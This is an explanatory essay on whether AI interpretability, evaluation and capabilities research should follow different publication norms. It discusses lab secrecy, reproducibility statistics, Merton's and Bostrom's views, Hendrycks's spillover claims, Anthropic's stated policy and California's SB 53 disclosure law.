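# Should interpretability, evaluation and capabilities research in AI follow different publication norms?

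## What the three kinds of research are, and how much of each is published

Research on artificial intelligence (AI) developed as an open field. People who found a better technique published it online or at a conference, and often released their code as well, so that others could check the work and build on it. A field's publication norms are its expectations about what researchers make public, when, and in how much detail. In AI, these norms are changing. The companies that build the strongest systems now keep much of their research private, largely to protect a commercial lead. Some researchers have another reason not to publish, which is that an advance may help someone misuse AI or hasten the arrival of systems that nobody knows how to control.

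People worry more about harm from some kinds of AI research than from others. Some research makes systems more capable. Other research tries to explain how systems work or to test what they might do, and people who fear powerful AI generally want more of this second kind. So a natural proposal is to freely publish work on understanding AI and hold back work on building it. Whether that makes sense depends a good deal on whether anyone can tell the two apart and on what researchers already publish.

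### Three kinds of research

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train a model to predict text by giving it an enormous number of examples and repeatedly adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that its predictions improve. Because nobody writes the weights by hand, developers don't know in advance everything the model can do, and they can't easily tell from the weights how it does it.

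Capabilities research aims mainly to make AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with less computing power. The standard example is *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, a design for language models. Earlier models mostly read a sentence word by word. A transformer lets every word draw on the other words at once, so training can run in parallel on many chips and take in far more data. Google used the design in its search engine, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models behind ChatGPT, as Márquez recounts in *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models*. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and reorganised itself to catch up.

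Interpretability research explains what happens inside a trained model, for example which internal parts produce a given answer. In May 2024 a team at the AI company Anthropic used a second, simpler network to break the internal activity of its model Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of "features", many of which became active in response to a recognisable subject. When the team increased the activity of a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the model mentioned the bridge in unrelated answers and even described itself as the bridge. This showed that the feature influenced what the model wrote and was not merely correlated with it.

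Evaluation is testing what a model can do or tends to do, including dangerous abilities such as helping with a biological weapon. In a harmless example, Owen Queen and James Zou at Stanford University retested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models. Within 15 months of publication, most of the findings had stopped holding or grown much weaker. Queen and Zou published the work directly on the code-sharing site GitHub in November 2026. Turner (2026), in *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, points out that months of peer review would probably have made the results out of date. Even a short delay can therefore remove much of the value of publishing an evaluation.

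These definitions sort work by its aim, and that is their weak spot, since a reader gets the content of a paper whatever its author had in mind. OpenAI's release of its "perplexity" record in November 2026 fits two of the definitions at once. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. If the model gave the *i*-th piece of a text the probability *p*ᵢ, then over *N* pieces

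log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ), with *n* = *N*,

so a model that predicted every piece with certainty would score zero, and lower is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common yardstick that could inform shared safety standards, and OpenAI's website files the post under safety as well as research. So far this is evaluation. But pretraining, the long first stage of building a language model, consists of pushing this very number down, and the teams that do it watch the number to see whether a change has worked. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, granted that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands, and judged that the urgency of common safety measures outweighed this.

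Showing rivals how advanced your work is is a fairly mild drawback. Spillover, a gain in AI capability that results from work done to understand or test AI, is a stronger concern. The record of how often it happens needs separate treatment.

### What a researcher can release or keep back

"Publish or don't" is too coarse a description of the choice. At least six things can come out separately:

- the existence of a result (a company announces that it has found a cheaper way to train models, and stops there);
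- the result itself, such as a score or a measured effect;
- the method, in enough detail for a skilled reader to follow;
- the code;
- the data, whether for training or for testing;
- the model's weights, which amount to the model itself: anyone with the right hardware can run and alter them, and nobody can call them back.

OpenAI's perplexity post is an almost pure example of publishing only a result. It gave numbers for 13 models on a test set drawn from the company's private code, but not the recipes behind the models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to these numbers. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after a break in February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. A rival can learn from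 this that something changed at OpenAI and when, but not what changed.

The method, code and data divide further. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, had a language model check 56,800 papers from five leading AI conferences, dating from 2014 to 2024, for seven items: open code, open datasets, the division of the data into parts for training and testing, an outline of the algorithm, the hardware, the software versions, and the set-up of the experiment. Each missing item puts a barrier in front of anyone who tries to repeat the work. Without code or an outline, the reader has to guess at details of the algorithm. Without the data, they must find or collect something comparable, and without the set-up they must search for workable settings by trial and error, which costs computing time. (Read from the other side, this is a list of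 what to leave out if you want to slow an imitator down.)

In an earlier test, researchers reproduced six of seven papers that shared both code and data, but only five of fifteen that shared data alone. Coakley and colleagues use these two rates, 86% and 33%, to estimate how much of the published literature an outsider could reproduce. In 2024, 64% of experimental papers shared both code and data and about 27% shared only data, which gives an estimate of about 64% (0.64 × 0.86 + 0.27 × 0.33). For 2014, when only 11% of papers shared both, the same calculation gives 28%. The exact percentages deserve little trust because the test samples were tiny, but sharing has clearly increased. The proportion of papers with neither code nor data fell from 29% to 4% over the decade.

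This kind of openness helps others check results, but it can be harmful when the result is an information hazard, a risk of harm from spreading true information. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who introduced the term in 2011, distinguished several types, which correspond roughly to the parts of a disclosure. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. The weights of a model that could help design such a virus would be a similar hazard. An idea hazard comes from the general idea, because a capable reader can work out the details alone. An attention hazard arises when publicity marks a particular fact as worth pursuing, though the fact may have been available all along.

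The types matter because holding back one part of a disclosure may do nothing about the hazard in another. If a laboratory announces a breakthrough but keeps the method secret, it protects the specifics but tells everyone else there is something to find. The success of staged disclosure, which means releasing a result in steps or different parts of it to different audiences, depends on how accurately its designers have judged where the danger is.

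### What companies hold back

Google DeepMind, Google's AI research arm, is the best-known case of a large laboratory tightening its publication norms. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google's DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules required several approvals for each paper. Papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images and the like) had to wait six months if the company considered them "strategic".

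Some papers were not published at all. According to the scientists cited in ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, these included papers with sensitive information about Gemini, Google's family of language models, and papers that compared Gemini unfavorably with its competitors. The scientists said DeepMind also blocked some papers on vulnerabilities in other companies' systems to avoid appearing hostile.

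The blocked papers include evaluations, so they don't fit the hope that companies will withhold capabilities research and publish the rest. By the definitions above, secrets about how Gemini works may well be capabilities research, but an unfavourable comparison and a report on a rival's vulnerabilities are both evaluations. All of the blocked papers could hurt Google by giving away an advantage, embarrassing the company or causing friction with competitors. Nothing in these accounts suggests that DeepMind was sorting papers by the danger they posed to the public.

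The evidence has gaps because the scientists were anonymous, some had already left, and nobody outside the company knows how many papers it delayed or blocked. DeepMind did not deny that the policy had changed. It said that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies to preserve its teams' ability to contribute to the wider research world, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*. Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, came close to confirming the motive in January 2026, when he told the journalist Reed Albergotti that commercial pressure meant some work "can't be shared quite as openly anymore". He called this a shame but understandable. One current DeepMind researcher told the *Financial Times*, in a remark that Márquez quotes, "I cannot imagine us putting out the Transformer paper for general use now."

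It is less clear how well the secrecy works. Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, reports that people at the top laboratories often say it makes no difference to progress, because staff move between companies so quickly that the research might as well be public. Nolan reports figures from the data firm Zeki that give this view some support. Of the researchers and advanced engineers who left DeepMind in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Hassabis disagrees, and counts the retreat from open research among the things that now slow AI down. Both views could be partly right. Researchers who change jobs take ideas and a sense of what works with them, but leave the code and the weights behind. A university group that hires nobody from DeepMind gets none of these. If so, an embargo keeps research from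 academics and independent critics more effectively than from the competitors it is aimed at.

DeepMind's embargo, as reported, applied to generative AI, so some of the alarm about it probably went too far. Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who heads the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine the release of another project as important as AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, under the new rules. But publishing a tool for biologists reveals much less about how to build a better Gemini than publishing generative AI research does.

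AI companies other than DeepMind also limit what is published. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) describes an industry that withholds key information, and Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators may publish about them.

Google's retreat from publishing matters more than most because Google used to publish so much. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) found that Google and Microsoft led the industry in AI publications and citations between 2010 and 2023. A lack of publications is harder to interpret when a company is young and never published much. It may be withholding important advances, or it may be selling a product built on other people's research and have nothing to report.

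### Counting papers by kind

Conference records are public, so they are the easiest place to look for the balance between the kinds of research. From 2019 to 2026, the three main machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted 55,794 papers (excluding NeurIPS 2026). A language model classified 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety from their titles and abstracts. The number of AI safety papers rose from 9 in 2019 (0.3% of that year's total) to 999 in 2026 (8.3%).

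Interpretability is the largest topic within that group, with 657 papers. Another 286 are on red-teaming, which means attacking a model on purpose to find its failures, and only 55 test for dangerous capabilities. These numbers are rough. The classification separates work on explainability, truthfulness and reliability from safety, but the boundary is unclear, so the 657 probably exclude some research that fits the definition of interpretability above. An ordinary test of how well models write code is also an evaluation, but it was most likely counted as general capabilities research. Much safety work appears in blog posts or preprints and never reaches a conference.

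Conference papers also come mostly from outside the leading companies. Google DeepMind's name appears on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. This helps explain why the papers Coakley and colleagues studied grew steadily more open while the companies became less so. A company that decides to keep a technique secret submits no paper at all, rather than a paper without code, so its secrecy doesn't lower the average openness of published papers.

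A tally of the companies' own output has the same problem, but worse. It covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's, and 233 papers from DeepMind's index. A language model judged from each title whether the work was about safety. The share of safety work appeared to be rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind, and falling at Anthropic. The result for Anthropic is surprising because it has the strongest reputation for safety, but this is partly explained by the tally missing a separate website where Anthropic publishes many of its safety results. The three companies are also hardly comparable, because a blog that announces products differs from an index of papers.

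The deeper objection is that the companies publish very little of their capabilities work on language models, and a share calculated from publications can't correct for what is missing. Suppose that safety makes up a fraction *s* of a laboratory's research, and that the laboratory publishes a fraction *a* of its safety work and a fraction *b* of everything else. The share of safety among its publications is then

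*sa* / (*sa* + (1 − *s*)*b*).

If a laboratory devotes a tenth of its effort to safety and publishes 80% of that work but only 10% of the rest, safety will make up 47% of its published research. If it then publishes only 5% of the rest, that share rises to 64%, even though the laboratory is doing no more safety work than before. DeepMind, by contrast, publishes a good deal of research on biology and other sciences, which reveals little about Gemini but makes its safety share look smaller than that of a company that works only on language models.

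Even a count of papers made after waiting six months or so could still miss successful capabilities research. DeepMind's embargo lasts about that long, but the scientists who described it said the company also blocked some papers outright. A technique can also earn money inside a product for years without anyone writing it up. To learn how much capabilities research goes unpublished, an outsider would need to know how much the companies do in total, and they don't release that information.

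## The case for open publication of all AI research

People who favour openness regard AI companies' secrecy as the main problem. They want capabilities, interpretability and evaluation research to follow one norm, under which researchers publish what they find and anyone who wants to hold something back has to give a good reason.

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024), the replication study behind the 86% and 33% figures above, proposes a rule of this sort for code and data. Authors would share both by default or argue why they couldn't, and if their reasons were poor, the journal or conference might reject the paper outright. The rule leaves room for exceptions such as copyright, which prevented Coakley and colleagues from posting the papers they analysed, so they posted the code that downloads and prepares them.

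### Merton's norm

The classic statement of the idea is *The Normative Structure of Science* (1942), by the American sociologist Robert Merton. Merton tried to infer the moral rules of science from what scientists do, what they write and what makes them indignant, and he found four. Three are that scientists should judge claims by impersonal standards, put the institution's demands ahead of private advantage, and suspend belief until the evidence is in. The fourth, which he called "communism" (his quotation marks), is that scientific findings belong to the community. Discoverers can claim only recognition. Boyle's law carries Boyle's name, for example, but Boyle and his heirs have no special right to use it.

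Secrecy is the opposite of this norm, and good intentions don't excuse it. Merton's example is Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left important discoveries unpublished, apparently out of modesty. Other scientists admired his talent but disapproved of his secrecy.

Merton thought scientists held the norm to be right in itself, but his essay also gives a practical reason for it. He doubted that scientists were more honest than other people, and explained the rarity of fraud in science by the fact that fellow experts can check results. A researcher who expects others to repeat an experiment has a strong reason to get it right, and if the result is wrong, somebody will probably find out. This works only if the researcher publishes enough detail for others to repeat the work. Merton added that this check weakens when scientists deal mainly with lay people, who often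 can't tell a sound claim from a spurious one. An AI company is in roughly this position when it tells customers and politicians how capable or safe its model is but leaves out the details an expert would need to check the claim.

Merton's picture of science was flattering, and later critics proposed "counternorms" that scientists also follow. In AI, the need for expert critics to correct errors may not require publication, because a large company employs plenty of experts who could check one another's work in private. But they share an employer, and so an interest in the result. This is a good reason to publish evaluations, since a bad score can cost the company sales. It is a weaker reason to publish a new training technique, because a company that fools itself about the technique wastes its own money and has a strong incentive to notice.

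Capabilities research also fits the norm awkwardly because much of it is engineering. Merton saw that common ownership of science conflicts with private ownership of technology, and quoted an American court's ruling that an inventor may withhold an invention from the public. People already disagreed about this when the French scientist Réaumur published his methods for making steel. Some found it strange that he had given away secrets, and he asked in reply whether our discoveries are so completely our own that the public has no right to them.

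Some advocates now defend openness on practical grounds alone. Carly Strasser (2026), in *Revisiting Open Science in the Age of AI*, looks back on a long career in open science, admits to having been "a bit fanatical", and now treats openness as a way to make research more rigorous and trustworthy. This position is easier to defend than Merton's moral rule, but it gives less reason to publish openly where doing so adds little rigour.

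### Checking the companies

The practical reason matters more in AI than in most fields because so few organisations build the leading systems. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, note that 90% of notable AI models in 2024 came from industry. They argue that outside scientists increasingly struggle to verify claims about closed systems because they can't see the training data, the design or how the systems fail. A general description of the method is not enough when small changes in data or settings can alter a result.

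Closed models also make otherwise open research harder to check. A university group can publish all its code, but if it ran its experiment on a company's closed model, other researchers can't inspect that model. Many researchers in poorer universities depend on free versions of commercial systems. As Chesterman and Loy point out, the company can restrict or withdraw these at any time, and after that nobody can repeat the experiments that used them.

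Advocates of a single norm have a good argument against publishing only the safety work. Suppose a company reports that its model refused 99% of dangerous requests. To interpret that result, an outsider would want to know how the company trained the model, especially whether it used requests like those in the test. Much of that information is capabilities research. If the company publishes the evaluation but keeps the training method secret, the outsider can't tell how far to trust the score.

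A second argument is that companies allowed to withhold dangerous research would also decide what counts as dangerous. DeepMind's scientists have already described the company blocking papers that were merely unflattering or awkward. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, foresaw that laboratories might use the risk of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves. However, they wanted established procedures and institutions to govern these decisions, rather than the more drastic remedy of publishing everything, so that other people would have grounds to accept them.

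Most recent campaigning for openness in AI has been about models rather than papers. In September 2026 the Open Source Initiative's *We Must Open the Frontier* supported calls for the United States to develop more open models. Many models that companies describe as open do not meet the organisation's definition of open-source AI, which requires that people be free to use, study, modify and share a system. Chesterman and Loy use the word "open-washing" for firms that release code and weights but withhold training data or evaluation tools. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) makes a similar complaint about the models OpenAI released in 2025, whose weights anyone can download, because OpenAI has not disclosed how it designed and trained them.

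With the weights alone, outside interpretability researchers can still look inside the model, and evaluators can test it without asking permission. But they can't see why the model turned out as it did, so even a successful campaign for open models would achieve only part of the openness Merton wanted.

### Secrecy and power

Companies need chips, data, skilled people and knowledge to build a leading AI system. Others can copy only the knowledge at almost no cost, usually from publications. Whittlestone and Ovadya warned that less openness could therefore give a few wealthy research groups and nations disproportionate control over AI.

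According to Chesterman and Loy, this control affects which research gets done. Companies' safety work tends to concentrate on the period before a model's release, on alignment (making a model pursue the goals its developers intend) and on testing. Problems that appear once people are using the model, such as bias, get less support. This can happen without companies suppressing anything, because they fund the questions that matter to them and nobody else has the access needed to study different ones.

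Voluntary promises offer little protection. According to *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), OpenAI said when it started in 2015 that it would encourage its researchers to publish code and would share any patents with the world. It released its first language model, GPT-1, with code and weights. In November 2026, it released its perplexity record but withheld the recipes behind the models.

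Publication can't redistribute chips, which weakens the argument that it would spread power. According to Chesterman and Loy, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence in 2021, and Google spent about as much on DeepMind alone. A university that learned how to build a frontier model still couldn't afford to build one. Published capabilities research might well benefit other rich companies most. That would at least spread control among several firms instead of one or two, but advocates have a much wider distribution in mind. Published interpretability and evaluation methods should do more for people with small budgets, who can apply them to existing models.

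### Knowing what is possible

People who try to protect others from misuse of AI, or to write rules for it, can hardly prepare for an ability they have never heard of. The most radical recent proposal based on this idea comes from the AI Futures Project, a group that is very worried about AI and is known for its scenario *AI 2027*. Its *Plan A*, published in July 2026, describes an arms control agreement under which the United States and China would jointly regulate the most advanced AI. The plan centres on "total research transparency". Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, explains that, roughly, everyone could see whatever any AI researcher can see, including training code and model designs, and run any experiment that any AI researcher can run. If one party disliked what another was doing, they would discuss it and perhaps agree to ban it.

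Someone who fears powerful AI can still want its methods published, because nobody can agree to stop a dangerous line of research without knowing that it exists. But the proposal depends on the power to stop that research. Under *Plan A*, two governments agree to regulate AI together before the research is opened to everyone. If researchers adopted the same transparency today, without the agreement, every developer would get its rivals' methods without anyone gaining a veto. *Plan A* therefore supports openness within a treaty much better than it supports openness as a habit of individual researchers.

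Researchers can also tell defenders about a finding before they tell everyone else. Whittlestone and Ovadya note that people who discover a computer security flaw commonly delay or coordinate its release so that others have time to build a defence. Whether full publication would help attackers or defenders more varies from case to case.

### What AI researchers have said

In 2019, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading machine-learning conferences (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). Of the 3,030 people they approached, 524 replied, or about 17%. Among respondents, 84% said that researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model.

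In the same survey, 59% of respondents favoured review before publication, in which an institution checks work for possible harms, and 33% opposed it. Researchers who were more familiar with AI safety were more likely to support such review, but their familiarity didn't predict how openly they thought research should be shared. Support for review doesn't necessarily mean opposition to openness, since a researcher can want someone to check for dangers and still expect nearly every paper to be published.

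Zhang and colleagues collected these answers in 2019, from people who had far weaker AI systems in mind than today's. In February that year, OpenAI had declined to release the full version of its language model GPT-2 immediately, citing possible misuse. Several prominent researchers criticised the decision, and one suggested that withholding the model was either futile or a way to create hype.

A team at University College London ran a larger survey in 2024 that covers some of the same ground. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports responses from more than 4,000 researchers. Most wanted advanced AI models to be open source, and a majority thought industry had too big a role in setting research priorities. The survey didn't define "open source", so some respondents may have meant downloadable weights and others much more. It had no question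 about review before publication, so it can't show whether the 59% has changed.

This support is easy to overstate. More than three quarters of the respondents worked in universities, where people have the most to gain from companies' openness. When asked for their greatest worry about AI, only about 3% named a threat to human existence, while nearly a quarter mentioned some form of misuse, overuse or uncritical use. The field's enthusiasm for open models therefore comes largely from people whose main worry isn't catastrophe. They may be right, but the number of people who share their view doesn't show that they are.

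### Publication cannot be undone

Publication can't be undone, whereas a company that keeps a result secret can still publish it later. This matters more as AI grows more capable, because a habit that was harmless for GPT-1 could be disastrous for a much stronger system, and people may recognise a dangerous paper only after they have read it. OpenAI came round to this view. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* quotes a statement that if AI is going to be extremely potent, "it just does not make sense to open-source". Experts disagree about how far to take the point. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites a poll in which they split over whether to ban future open models that could help create weapons of mass destruction.

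One common reply is that somebody else will publish the result anyway. It is less helpful to the open side than it looks. Suppose that a laboratory could delay a result until it learned whether the result was dangerous. Let *b* be the benefit of having the result public in the meantime, *p* the probability that it is dangerous, and *H* the harm it would then do. Delay is worthwhile if *pH* is greater than *b*. Now add a probability *r* that a rival publishes the same thing first. The delay prevents less harm, (1 − *r*)*pH*, but it also costs the public less, (1 − *r*)*b*, since the rival's paper brings the benefits along with the dangers. The likely rival makes the decision matter less and doesn't change which side comes out ahead. For that, secrecy must have some further cost *c* of its own, such as lost trust or the expense of keeping the secret. Delay then pays only if

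(1 − *r*)(*pH* − *b*) > *c*,

and when a rival is almost certain to publish, even a small *c* is enough to tip the balance towards openness.

A better reply is that secrecy can do permanent damage too. If one company gets far enough ahead in private, publishing its methods later may not let anyone catch up. If an unpublished safety test has a flaw that outsiders would have spotted, people may come to depend on the tested model before anyone finds the flaw. These risks undermine the idea that secrecy is always the cautious choice. They don't show that any particular paper is safe to publish, and someone who expects AI to be able to kill millions of people will reasonably think that publication could do more damage than secrecy.

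An advocate of open research could also accept publishing by default, with an exception for the rare result that would plainly help someone build a weapon. *Beyond the binary*, from the think tank CFG, argues for a similar "selective openness" in releasing model weights, partly so that today's choices don't rule out safe openness later, when models may be more capable and harder to govern. For papers, someone would have to look for dangerous results before publication, which is what 59% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents wanted.

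Exceptions of this kind work well for a single dangerous paper, but they do much less for people who fear that AI as a whole is advancing too fast. No sensible reviewer would stop a paper that makes training 2% cheaper, yet fifty such papers, if their savings compound, cut the cost by almost two thirds. Anyone who wants to prevent that has to object to the whole category of work.

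## The case for publishing work on understanding AI and withholding work on building it

Few people who object to capabilities research as a category want all AI research to become secret. Many propose a split norm, under which researchers would go on publishing interpretability and evaluation work but keep capabilities work to themselves. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody knows how to make a very powerful AI system reliably do what its developers intend, and finding out will take time.
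2. Published capabilities research shortens that time, because every developer can use it.
3. Published interpretability and evaluation research helps more people use the time well, and does little to shorten it.
4. So researchers should publish work on understanding AI and withhold work on building it.

Even Anthropic, which builds these systems, accepted in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that nobody yet knew how to train very powerful AI to be "robustly helpful, honest, and harmless". But extra time is of limited use to safety researchers who have nothing to study. Anthropic also argues that much safety research needs large models, because some of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human ability and some safety techniques don't work on small ones. This is a reason to build strong models but not obviously a reason to publish how, since a company can study its own model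 and keep its methods private.

Even a paper about understanding AI may speed up its development a little, so publishing one involves a trade. Suppose that safety researchers have *T* years left and do *S* units of useful work a year. A paper that makes their work faster by a fraction *g*, but cuts the remaining time by a fraction *d*, leaves them with

(1 + *g*) × (1 − *d*) × *ST*

units in all. This is an improvement if *g* is greater than *d*/(1 − *d*), which for small numbers is almost the same as *g* > *d*. If ten years remain and the paper brings powerful AI forward by a week, *d* is about 0.2%, so the paper has to speed up safety research by about 0.2% to be worth publishing. In a field of 1,000 people, that is the work of two. The argument can therefore tolerate some spillover. Nobody can measure *g* or *d* for a real paper, though, which is why people who accept this reasoning want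 a rule of thumb for whole categories of research.

### Differential technological development

The argument rests on what Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), called differential technological development. The principle is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less dangerous. Bostrom doubted that any ban could stop the world from developing a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but he thought people could affect how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. In biotechnology, for instance, they could speed up vaccines, drugs and sensors, and delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

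This principle supports the split norm only if powerful AI is one of the technologies to delay. But in 2002 Bostrom counted superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) among the technologies worth having early, because it could help the world cope with other dangers and because people would have to face its own dangers at some point anyway. Someone who still holds that view can accept the principle and reject the norm.

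Fifteen years later, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom came closer to a split norm. He wrote that openness about safety techniques seemed "unambiguously good", at least if it didn't reveal too much else. One reason was that outside scrutiny may help more with safety than with capability, since developers can more easily fool themselves about whether their AI is safe than about whether it works.

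Bostrom was more worried about openness in science and code, though mainly for a reason that the four steps leave out. He expected a bit more openness to have only a modest effect on the overall speed of AI development, but a larger one on the gap between competitors. If every developer has the same algorithms, more of them will be close to the front, and the leader can't slow down without risking its lead. In his example, a developer has finished a very powerful system and needs six more months to design and test the controls for it. A developer with a year's lead could take the six months, but one with a six-week lead would be overtaken if it did, possibly by someone less careful. A safety measure that made the AI run a hundred times slower would create the same problem.

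On this view, capabilities research could be worth withholding even if publishing it would barely speed up the field, provided that secrecy keeps a careful developer ahead. The argument fails if the leading company is careless, because secrecy would then protect that company's lead.

Bostrom also thought early secrecy might achieve nothing, because ideas withheld long before the final stage would probably have spread by then anyway. He judged almost any increase in openness desirable in the near term. This objection to secrecy weakens as very powerful AI gets closer. He suggested that a project might start open and close later, but noted that a developer free to close can't credibly promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

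### Hendrycks's claim of little spillover

The split norm works only if research on understanding AI adds little to capabilities. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has defended this claim more firmly than most. In 2022 he and a co-author went through a list of safety topics and asked how much progress on each would help general capabilities. They wrote that transparency, their word for work that makes the inside of a model understandable, was not "having any impact on capabilities research", and that its insights hadn't helped anyone work out how to improve a model.

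Hendrycks repeated the point in 2023 in the comments under *Request: stop advancing AI capabilities*, a post that suggested studying how models work as an alternative to improving them. He said transparency research had almost no spillover into capabilities and challenged a critic to name one major advance it had decisively influenced, which at least one reader thought they could do.

The claim depends partly on where the boundary between understanding AI and building it lies. Hendrycks and his co-author left out scaling laws, which predict how a model improves with more data and computing power, and conceded that such work may well spill over. The exclusion seems fair, since a scaling law doesn't explain what happens inside a model, but many people would describe work on scaling laws as research on understanding AI.

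A bigger difficulty is that the same post rated transparency lowest for tractability. Researchers had missed the goals they set themselves, such as finding a function that someone else had hidden in a model. So in 2022 transparency research wasn't helping capabilities, but it wasn't yet doing much for safety either. A tool that can't find a planted fault probably can't show an engineer why a model performs badly. Better tools may be useful for both safety and capabilities, and the record from the years when the tools didn't work is weak evidence about whether they will be.

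Hendrycks has also proposed checking research case by case, which avoids having to sort it by its aim. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) introduced a sheet that researchers can attach to a paper to analyse its effect on extreme risks, including spillover. Hendrycks wants researchers to measure this effect rather than rely on intuition, by applying their technique to a model and then testing the model for both safety and general ability.

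Hendrycks's example is anomaly detection, in which a model flags inputs unlike those it trained on. Models that classify ordinary images more accurately also tend to be better at flagging strange ones. By this test, a technique that only moves a model along that trend is no different from capabilities research, whatever its author intended. But if the trend held, even a perfect classifier would score only about 88% on a standard measure of anomaly detection, where guessing scores 50%. Scoring higher requires techniques that improve detection without improving classification, and he wants more of these.

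Many existing measures of safety do badly on this kind of check. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate closely with general capability, so a company could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress on safety.

The check measures only what a technique does to today's model, but a published idea may help someone build a different model next year. It can also miss commercial effects. If a technique stops a model from confidently stating falsehoods but leaves its general ability unchanged, businesses that had refused to use the model may start paying for it, and the developer can spend the money on a bigger one.

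### What developers say about withholding

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it expected to move towards something like a split norm. It published most of its research at the time, but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this and make sharing safety, policy and standards research more important. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it gave no details of the model's size, design or training, citing both competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the bigger reason at the time.

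Anthropic gave a purer safety reason in the same month. It divided its research into three kinds. It "generally" doesn't publish capabilities research, because it does "not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". Alignment science, at the other end, includes interpretability and tests of whether models are really safe. What Anthropic calls alignment capabilities falls in between and covers new ways to train models to be more helpful, honest and harmless.

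A split norm is hard to apply to that middle kind. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the sort they prefer. RLHF helped turn language models into products, and people who worry about AI still argue about whether it was safety research. Anthropic maintains that it was, because later safety techniques built on it. The company itself publishes some research on building AI when the aim is to make AI safer, including Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles.

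The document was still on Anthropic's website in July 2026, so it is the closest thing the company has to a current public policy on the question. It is more a description of usual practice than a commitment. The word "generally" allows exceptions, and Anthropic didn't explain who decides on them. DeepMind's embargo and OpenAI's silence about its training recipes are harder to read as safety policies.

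A company can also speed up its rivals by releasing products, even if it publishes no papers. Anthropic recognised this. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it, then began to deploy it once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A commenter on a forum copy of *Anthropic's Core Views on AI Safety* had heard from an employee that the company wanted to stay near the front of the field without leading it, but still feared that its rivalry with OpenAI was accelerating AI. Anthropic later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it described as advancing the frontier. Competitors learn less about methods from a product than from a paper, but the product may do more to speed them up.

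### Disclosure laws in California and Europe

Lawmakers have written part of the split norm into law, though not to slow AI down. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, aims to produce evidence about AI's risks that can inform later policy. The governor signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. In *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), the law firm DLA Piper expected it to be the broadest public transparency law for AI developers in the United States.

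SB 53 requires every developer of frontier models to publish a report on each new model it releases, covering matters such as the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. In their reports, they must summarise their assessments of those risks and disclose whether outside evaluators took part. However, the law firm ZwillGen notes that developers may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

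Other information goes only to officials. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Officials may share a report with other parts of government, but must first consider the risk to the developer's trade secrets, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law exempts the reports from the California Public Records Act, so the public can't obtain them through a records request, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

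SB 53 therefore covers only half of the split norm. It requires companies to publish some of what they know about their models' dangers, but it leaves them free to publish their training methods or keep them secret.

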